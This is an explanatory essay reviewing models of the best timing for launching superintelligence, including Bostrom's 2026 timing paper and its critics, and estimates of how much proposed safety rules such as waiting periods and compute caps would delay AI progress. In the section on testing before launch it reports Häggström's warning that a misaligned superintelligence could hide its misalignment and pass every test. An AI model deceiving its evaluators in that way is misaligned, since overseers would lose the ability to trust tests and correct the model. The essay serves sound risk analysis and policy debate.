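Faster growth shortens the time people spend living with dangerous technologies, but launching superintelligence sooner doesn't in itself make the launch safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the danger of developing a technology by making the risk at any moment depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk. If ζ is below 1, faster progress is safer, and if it is above 1, progress is more dangerous when many developments happen at once. That could easily be true of AI, since a company that builds three generations of models in a year has little time to learn from each one's failures.

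A good policy response strengthens the case for speed. Once people have begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk unless ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values used in the simulation. But this high threshold assumes that one safety measure can protect against many dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects against accidents at every laboratory, whereas protective equipment helps only the laboratory that has it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared protection.

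The model also assumes that all technologies, including protective ones, speed up together. The paper gives a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. Faster progress then reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. AI companies can double their computing power much faster than governments can write treaties, so the counterexample may describe AI better than the main model.

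A third difficulty is that people may spend less on safety than they should. One participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, argues that countries that fear being conquered by a rival will develop dangerous technology no matter how rich they are.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their case for growth is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because richer societies regulate more strictly. It would be inconsistent to use the model to defend rapid AI development while opposing such regulation.

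### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that a high risk of extinction makes preventing extinction less valuable than people think, because a species in constant danger probably has a short future anyway.

Suppose each century of human life is worth v and humanity has a chance r of dying out in every century (a different r from Binder's). The expected value of the future is

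v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the extinction risk r is 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries of life. Suppose someone eliminates this century's risk but cannot change any later risk. This removes a chance r of losing this century and everything after it, which together are worth v/r if humanity survives this century, where v is the value of one century of life. The gain is r × v/r = v, so removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of life, whether r is 20% or 2%.

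The result changes if later centuries are more valuable. If value rises with the square of time, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 4.5 centuries at today's value, instead of a tenth of a century. But removing a tenth of a 0.2% risk is worth almost 50,000 centuries, so pessimism about extinction still weakens the case for preventing it.

The case for reducing risk is stronger if the danger is temporary. The table gives the value, in centuries of life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming that risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and lower afterwards.

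| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad finds the usual reasons to expect safety unconvincing. He sees little reason to think a few colonists on Mars could resist a superintelligence that had taken over Earth, although settling other planets would protect people from asteroids. He also criticises Aschenbrenner's early model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their revised model avoids this objection. Thorstad also objects that countries tend to underinvest in safety because each would rather leave the cost to the others, and this objection still applies.

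In a footnote, he sets aside what may be the best reason to expect safety, which is that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by giving a single authority the power to manage every other risk. If a well-built superintelligence would do that, a successful launch leads to a very long future, and even a small improvement in the chance of success justifies a long delay. With a billion-year future, raising that chance from 99% to 100% is worth a delay of 10 million years. But if humanity will always face a 20% risk of extinction per century, its expected future is about 450 years, and the same improvement is worth a delay of only four or five years.

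*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, argues that yearly extinction risk could be much lower than the 0.1% that economists often assume. Even if 0.1% and 0.01% are equally plausible, humanity's expected future is 5,500 years, rather than the 1,000 implied by 0.1% alone, because most of the expected length comes from the possibility that the risk is only 0.01%.

Even if the danger never ends, Thorstad's argument doesn't favour launching immediately. The best wait in Binder's model doesn't depend on how much the future is worth. Suppose the permanent risk is 20% per century, or about 0.22% a year, and launch risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then about 22 years, even if life before the launch counts for nothing. It rises to 28 years if a year of present-day life is worth half as much as a year after a good launch.

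## Timing models for people alive today

The waits of 22 to 29 years in Binder's model maximize humanity's chance of survival. A 70-year-old may care more about living to see the launch. If deaths from ordinary causes count as a loss, each year of waiting does much more harm, and on some assumptions the best wait falls from decades to months.

### The concession of 2003

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* puts safety first but makes an exception for the person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only because it cuts existing lives short. This view mostly leaves future people out of the calculation, because any policy with large effects also changes who comes into existence, and so makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off.

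In that case, how bad extinction would be depends on how long people now alive could otherwise live. If they would all die at the usual age, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom considered this a large disaster, but roughly comparable with poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important goal among several. The stakes are higher if some of them might live long enough to share in the settlement of space. Given how often technological forecasts fail, he thought it unwise to put that chance below about 1%.

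Even a 1% chance of living to benefit from future technology could be worth an enormous amount, unless extra resources soon stop improving a person's life. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers. People can benefit only if they are still alive when it arrives, so Bostrom argued that a person-affecting utilitarian should emphasise speed. He did not say how to weigh speed against safety until *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 23 years later.

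### Forty years or 1,400

The simplest model in the 2026 paper allows only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today have 40 more years on average, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Someone whose risk stayed at that level could expect to live about 1,400 years.

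If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 97%

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence does not cure ageing and adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%, or 67% if those years are twice as good. Bostrom adds that x is the chance of extinction, not of misalignment. A misaligned AI might leave some or all people alive, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher still.

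The 97%, like the largest figures in Jones's tables, comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever. Anyone who can also wait for a safer launch should usually refuse such a gamble.

### The best time to launch

Bostrom's second model lets the launch risk fall while people wait. The number of years' wait that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

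where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| t* | best wait, in years | 0.67 |
| p₀ | chance that a launch today kills everyone | 0.2 |
| g | share of the remaining launch risk that a year of safety work removes | 0.1 |
| r | the same rate in continuous form, −ln(1 − g) | 0.105 |
| m₀ | yearly risk of death before superintelligence, 1/40 | 0.025 |
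| m₁ | yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 | 0.0007 |

In the example, launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The sum m₀ + r is 0.130 and the difference m₀ − m₁ is 0.0243, so the expression in square brackets is 0.2 × 5.37, or 1.07. Dividing its logarithm, 0.071, by 0.105 gives a delay of 0.67 years, or about eight months. By then the launch risk has fallen to about 19%. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

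The formula amounts to waiting until launch risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This is almost the same as Binder's rule, b/(b + r), with a person's yearly risk of death in place of humanity's yearly risk of destruction. The same inputs gave a wait of 29 years on the impersonal view because each year of waiting had only a 0.1% chance of losing what mattered, compared with 2.5% here.

In this model, an immediate launch gives people an average of 1,120 more years of life, and the best wait, eight months, adds less than one year to that. Any wait of up to about 16 months is at least as good as launching immediately. A wait of 29 years would cut the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to under 1%, but it would reduce that average to about 690 years, because about half of the people now alive would die before the launch.

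The case for hurrying depends on a successful launch giving people very long lives, but the exact figure of 1,400 years matters little. If a launch gave people a million years, the best wait would be about five months. But if it only raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, they should wait almost 11 years.

Bostrom gives the best waits for a wide range of risks and rates of safety progress, some of them deliberately extreme.

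| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | none | none | never launch |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

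As in Binder's model, the longest waits occur when safety progress is slow but not negligible, and here the starting risk must also be high. If launching carries a 50% risk of killing everyone and that risk falls by only 1% a year, people maximise their life expectancy by launching immediately.

Anyone who repeats the calculation each year eventually reaches the point where launching is best, because launch risk keeps falling while the threshold stays the same. This holds even though there will always be living people with decades ahead of them.

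### Too many early deaths

The model makes short delays look much more harmful than they are because it gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual rate is just under 0.8%. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years left to live, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die late. But the harm of a short delay depends on how many people die in the early years.

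Setting the death rate, m₀, to 0.8% in Bostrom's formula raises the best wait from eight months to almost 11 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen to about 6%. Today's population will age during the wait, so its death rate will rise. A rate of 1% gives a wait of almost nine years and a launch risk of 8%. Bostrom did not make this calculation. With these inputs, a person-affecting view supports a pause of most of a decade, though it still favours a much earlier launch than the impersonal view does.

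### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three refinements to the basic model, each building on the last. The table, drawn from his results, shows how each changes the best waiting time when launch risk falls by 10% a year.

| What the model includes | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also a 3% yearly discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
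| Also life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years |
| Also aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Perhaps surprisingly, discounting future years makes people willing to wait longer before launching AI, because it reduces what they could gain from a launch more than what they could lose. It reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, but has little effect on the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy.

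A higher discount rate shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. With a starting risk of 50% and no difference in quality of life, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

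A better life after launch is a reason to launch sooner, but once that life is good enough, improving it further barely matters because the decision then depends on the chance of getting it. With a 3% discount rate and launch risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34%.

The last refinement accounts for risk aversion, since most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom models this by raising a person's total good years, after discounting, to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics studies. Doubling the total then makes a life only about 1.67 times as valuable. With a starting risk of 20%, this moves the best launch time from immediately to 1.1 years later. The risk at launch falls to 17.9%, which is still a very large risk to take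 with everyone's life.

A more realistic death rate (m₀ = 0.8%) also lengthens the wait from none to about two years when discounting is combined with a life twice as good, even without risk aversion.

### The old, the young and the worst off

Averaging over the world's population hides a conflict between age groups. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low yearly risk of death that everyone would have after a successful launch in the model, so she loses almost nothing by waiting while she is young. For someone with a 10% chance of dying each year, the basic formula favours an immediate launch even if the risk from launching is as high as about 48%, provided that risk falls by 10% for each year of delay.

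Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this priority usually favours an earlier launch, because the old and sick cannot wait for a safer one, and people with miserable lives have less to lose and more to gain. He notes that people in poor countries have a lower average remaining life expectancy than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He does not calculate how much this priority would shorten the wait.

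Whether giving extra weight to the badly off favors an earlier or later launch depends on who counts as badly off. If having few years left is a misfortune, old people get the extra weight and the launch should come sooner. If having lived only a few years so far is a misfortune, the young get it instead. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He does not think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug just for having lived fewer years.

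On a different view, about 70 years make a full life and living longer adds little. This would favour a significantly later launch, because the old would have little left to gain while the young could lose decades. Bostrom suspects that people find the view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not of how large a risk they would impose on their grandchildren to do so.

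### Fast to capability, then a brief pause

Under the assumptions so far, safety improves at a steady rate and anyone could launch superintelligence at any time. But nobody can launch it yet, and safety research may speed up once there is a finished system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until superintelligence is technically ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before full deployment.

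During the first phase, researchers can work only on weaker systems and on theories that may not carry over to the real one. Once the real system exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help make it safe. Bostrom expects rapid progress that then slows, because researchers solve the easier problems first. In one of his schedules, the launch risk is 20% at the start of the pause and falls as follows:

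| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Very slow progress | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

With this schedule and the earlier model's discounting, quality of life and risk aversion, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one stage of progress gives way to the next, so the recommended length comes almost directly from Bostrom's guesses about how long each stage lasts. If the fast stage lasted three years instead of one, a longer pause could easily be best.

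The death rate matters less in this model. Bostrom finds that if ordinary mortality falls to one in 1,400 a year as soon as the system is ready, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% is still 1.3 years. The best pause rises to 5.1 years if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5%. If mortality doubles instead, the pause shrinks to less than seven months. Bostrom considers a rise in mortality more likely than a fall, because AI just short of superintelligence could spread biological weapons or set off a war, whereas new medicines take years to test and distribute.

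A treatment for ageing that arrived without superintelligence would greatly strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, because the extra risk of death would then be smaller than that of a ten-year wait today. Some critics object that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely such a treatment is. This is fair, because much of the urgency in his paper comes from deaths that ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from weaker AI, might also prevent.

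Bostrom then asks what would happen if people could also speed up the first phase. Suppose superintelligence is five years away, launch risk is 20% today, and that risk falls by 5% a year until the system is ready. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once the system is ready and launch at a risk of about 9.4%. If people could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to accept it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch at a risk of 10.5%. They would accept about one extra percentage point of risk to launch four and a half years sooner. On the impersonal view that would be a terrible trade, because avoiding a percentage point of existential risk is worth millions of years of delay.

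At a starting risk of 80%, speed no longer helps, and the best launch date is 2.2 years after the system would have been ready anyway. For less extreme risks, Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards the capability and be ready to slow down just before full deployment.

The advice assumes that the pause will still be possible when the time comes. In the model, the only drawback of hurrying is the loss of some early safety research. In practice, a race may leave several companies so close together that none can stop without being overtaken. Bostrom himself says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A leader could use those months for a short pause, but a pause of more than a year would need rivals or governments to cooperate. Anyone who hurries without making sure they can pause later could end up launching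 at close to the full initial risk.

### Testing before the launch

If the launch date is fixed in advance, developers can't adjust it to what researchers learn along the way. In his most elaborate model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its launch risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its launch risk, so a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time.

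The average risk falls from 50% at first to 40% by the first test. The estimate then drops to about 24% if the system passes or rises to about 64% if it fails. The best plan therefore makes the launch date depend on test results, with an early launch after repeated passes and a long delay after repeated failures. Under the schedule in the table, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years for one whose initial risk was 99%.

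Testing can either lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. Under that schedule, Bostrom finds that testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the third stage is twice as fast, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. The overall benefit is under 4% in every case. Bostrom attributes the small benefit partly to having modeled the tests as infrequent and insensitive, and notes that real tests could also show researchers what to fix.

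But real tests could also be worse than those in Bostrom's model, which work because a dangerous system fails them more often than a safe one. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. Such a system might pass every test, and each pass would bring the launch closer. Bostrom adds that the people in charge must be willing to let the results change their decision.

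### Is the gamble like killing most people?

Bostrom says in a footnote that launch risk can represent the expected share of humanity that dies. Critics responded that if only the expected share matters, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it to the first, since the survivors could have children and rebuild.

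In reply, he denied having shown that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk up to that level, and his later models account for risk aversion and other factors it omits. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He added that killing some people by lottery would leave the survivors and the victims with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians object to even when everyone had the same chance.

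These replies do not fully answer the objection. The later models lower the risk at launch but leave it high. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, people in the basic timing model launch when the risk is still 32%, so the critics can restate their deal with a third of humanity dying. The distinction between killing and allowing death is also doubtful here, because somebody has to decide to launch, and a company that does so at a known risk of 32% is doing more than letting progress happen. It is also hard to believe that greater equality makes the death of everyone better than the death of most people.

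The objection has force because most people want humanity to continue, and the model gives that no weight. Even a modest weight makes a large difference. In the example with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the future safer for later generations. They could then wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and launch risk would fall to about 6% instead of 19%. This calculation uses Bostrom's high death rate. With a more realistic rate, the same sacrifice would allow a longer wait.

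A related complaint is that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome. A badly built superintelligence, or one that obeyed a cruel ruler, might keep people alive in terrible conditions. Suppose one failed launch in ten gave people lives as bad as a successful launch would make them good, and just as long. In the basic model, this has the same effect as raising the initial risk from 20% to 22%, and the best wait increases from eight months to about 19 months.

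### Children, consent and the limits of the model

People also want things that a count of good years leaves out. One critic wants to live in a world they understand, for their children to be happy, and for the world not to end. The critic also complains that in the comparison with surgery, a planner decides when to operate and the patient's wishes play no part.

In reply, Bostrom argued that concern for children favours a later launch, but people also love their parents, who have less time left, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He added that AI could help people understand the world, which is already full of devices most cannot explain, and that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the options. But he accepted that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had planned to include in the same paper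 and then set aside.

That omission is the most important one. Love for parents may balance love for children, but nothing similar offsets the wish that humanity should survive. Another critic argues that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and there might now be nobody left. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because earlier generations had no technology that could plausibly have made them live for centuries. But it shows how much one generation could justify risking on everyone else's behalf by this reasoning.

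Bostrom treats the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics and does not claim that it is correct. In an opening note, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The paper leaves out the moral status of digital minds and other questions that he considers relevant but hard to handle. It assumes a single moment of launch, though the real process may be gradual. Bostrom stresses that nobody can simply choose the date, that attempts to impose a pause could backfire or lead to a permanent one, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

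Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first, especially if a catastrophe might come before they get to the rest. The charge of deniability is hard to prove, and philosophers often work out what follows from a view they do not hold. But the way the paper presents its results gives the criticism some basis. In the conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, which is true only if one accepts the person-affecting view or something close to it.

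Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these gambles. He thinks most would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this. If he is right, a defender of the model would have to say that people misunderstand their own interests, and Häggström rejects that kind of paternalism when everyone's life is at stake.

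His own requirement is informed consent. He admits that asking every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A majority vote would still let some people risk the lives of others, and the vote might well split by age and health, since a sick 80-year-old and a healthy 20-year-old have different reasons to wait.

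## Measurements and simulations of how far safety rules slow AI

Governments can't directly choose how long to delay superintelligence, although most of the models so far assume that someone can. A government can require tests, limit how a company uses its chips or forbid some uses of a new AI system, but the law doesn't set the length of the delay that results. Estimates from late 2026 of the delay from real proposals range from two days to about a year, far less than the decade or more that is optimal in several of those models.

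Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that a rule can slow AI only by reducing research inputs, such as computing power and labour, or by making companies use those inputs less efficiently. Most proposals from 2026 restrict computing power or labour. Safety training mainly affects efficiency, and researchers have studied its drawbacks for longer.

### What safety training costs

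Training a model to behave safely can make it worse at other things, a loss researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions, and its scores on some standard language tests fell. Mixing ordinary text back into the training greatly reduced the loss. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found a similar trade-off in models that reason in writing before they answer. Training these models to refuse harmful requests made them safer but worse at reasoning. Bare refusals did much more damage than examples in which a model reasoned its way to a safe answer, so the loss depends a good deal on the training method.

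We can compare lower test scores with a pause by converting the loss into time. Suppose safety training removes as much capability as a company normally gains in a month. Each of its models is then about a month behind where it would have been. The gap stays at a month unless the loss grows with capability or the weaker models slow the research that produces their successors. If progress doubles in speed, the company makes up the same loss in two weeks.

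Restrictions on how a model reasons could slow development more. Larsen and Dean mention a rule against "neuralese", which is reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read. If neuralese turned out to be much more efficient than words, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable might fall further behind each year.

### How fast AI research is moving

A month of delay means losing more progress when research is moving quickly. From August to October 2026, staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on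 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many capability tests have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

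Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR took no payment for the work and was free to publish its main conclusions, so I would still give them considerable weight.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double, assuming better methods supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. Cotra widens this range to between two and three times because METR's figures are uncertain.

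Finding better methods takes researchers and chips for experiments. If labour and chips are equally important, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be doing four to nine times as much work to make discoveries two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. This estimate rests on a long chain of rough assumptions, although Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

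Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI caused less of the acceleration than METR's figures suggest. As researchers became faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, but that does not cover the computing power used for experiments. When Tadepalli counts the extra chips for research, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If he is right, keeping new models out of research would slow Anthropic less than METR's figures suggest, and limiting its chips would slow it more.

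Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability. A rule that limits only the size of training runs therefore does not restrict the larger source of progress. Chips still matter, because researchers need them to test which algorithms work.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks necessarily speeds up progress. Commenting on Anthropic's figures for automation, he points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off. METR's study partly addresses this doubt because it measures the models' capabilities rather than how many tasks staff delegate. But most of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where gains in capability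 are easiest to see.

### The rules on offer

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three would cause little delay if companies could do the work alongside development and no model failed.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a significantly more capable model. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Customers would not have to wait for the model.

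Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The delay runs from November to January and is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, according to a passage of the essay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

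One reader asked whether the delay was real, since a company that had just finished pretraining some models might have planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Anthropic has published nothing that settles this. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capability work to safety, which could slow it more than postponing the training run.

Larsen and Dean prefer a compute cap, which limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to making AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% to serve customers. With the cap in place, it uses 19% for capability research and 51% to serve customers, with most of the rest going to safety research and monitoring. The company keeps all its chips but has to put the computing power above the cap to other uses. Their estimate of the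 resulting delay assumes a cap of 15%.

AI developers can do some extra safety research without delaying new capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes between taking the computing power for it from customers and taking it from capability research. If it comes from customers, they get worse service, but new capabilities still arrive on schedule. With the model's standard settings, a rule that also cuts capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point more than a rule that takes computing power only from customers. If that result held in practice, it would be an argument against delay, but it depends, like Gan's other model, on a guess about how productive safety research is.

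Amodei would also let the government block models whose capabilities have outrun their safety. No one can say in advance how long such a rule would delay AI, since it might cause no delay if safety work went well or many years of delay if it stalled. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects endless disputes over which models are safe enough, and thinks compute caps are more promising. Caps are appealing partly because the size of the restriction is known from the start.

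### How a rule becomes a delay

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AI above a given level of capability is developed, so the group judges a rule by how long it delays certain milestones. One is an AI as good as the top human researchers at AI research, which would let a company fully automate that research. Another is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

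The group's simulation follows a company's chips, staff and best AI model over time. At each moment, it estimates how much the model adds to research by writing code and judging which experiments are worth running. The model's contribution, human labour and the chips available for experiments determine how quickly methods improve. Better methods and larger training runs produce a better model, which adds more to research. The model reaches a milestone when its capability rises to a set level.

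To test a rule, the forecasters change the part of this loop that the rule affects. Under a 90-day waiting period, researchers must use the best model from 90 days ago. Under a compute cap, they have fewer chips for experiments and training. Many inputs are guesses, so the forecasters run the simulation with a wide range of values and report the median delay.

| Rule | What arrives later | Median delay |
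|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
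| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The first five rows come from Lifland and the last from Larsen and Dean. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI research increasingly speeds itself up, so the last row measures something slightly different from the others. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high and admits that it is generous to assume a waiting period would cover every small improvement to a model. These forecasters want a much longer slowdown, so low estimates for Amodei's proposals and a high one for their own compute cap both support their case, although their method would produce this pattern even without bias.

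A waiting period causes a delay of roughly its own length in reaching AI that can fully automate AI research. The delay in reaching AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is almost twice as long. The delay grows because a slightly worse model does slightly worse research, which further delays its successor.

Suppose four successive AI models take eight, four, two and one months to build. If developers must wait two and a half months before using each model to help build the next, the wait adds less than a third to the eight-month cycle but makes the one-month cycle three and a half times as long. In practice the delay would be shorter, because staff and older models keep working during the wait. A waiting period therefore slows development only a little while its speed depends on humans, and much more once it depends on AI.

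Requiring companies to wait before using a new model for research could rule out the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can shoot up without limit only if the time AI takes for each round of self-improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four rounds a year, and a 14-day wait to about 26.

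A compute cap has a large effect immediately. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 15%, the second term falls to about 52% of its previous value. Software progress would then run at roughly half speed even if the researchers worked as fast as before. They would probably work more slowly, because they get help from AI models that run on the same chips. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the two rules, using the cap to slow research immediately and the waiting period to slow it later.

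If background risk is 0.1% a year and the rule has no chance of becoming permanent, a five-month delay passes the test from the start of the report if it raises the chance of a good outcome by at least about 0.03 percentage points. A one-year delay has to raise it by at least 0.08 points. On the person-affecting view, these thresholds are about 0.3 and 0.7 points if the AI would prevent all ordinary deaths from the day it arrived, and lower if it would prevent only some of them.

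### Why a six-week training delay costs two or three days

Anthropic postponed one training run, but its researchers kept working. They can spend the six weeks testing new methods and improving existing models, using the chips that the run would have occupied. When pretraining starts in January, it will benefit from whatever they have learned. Dangerous capabilities arrive slightly later, mainly because researchers don't have the next model to help them in the meantime.

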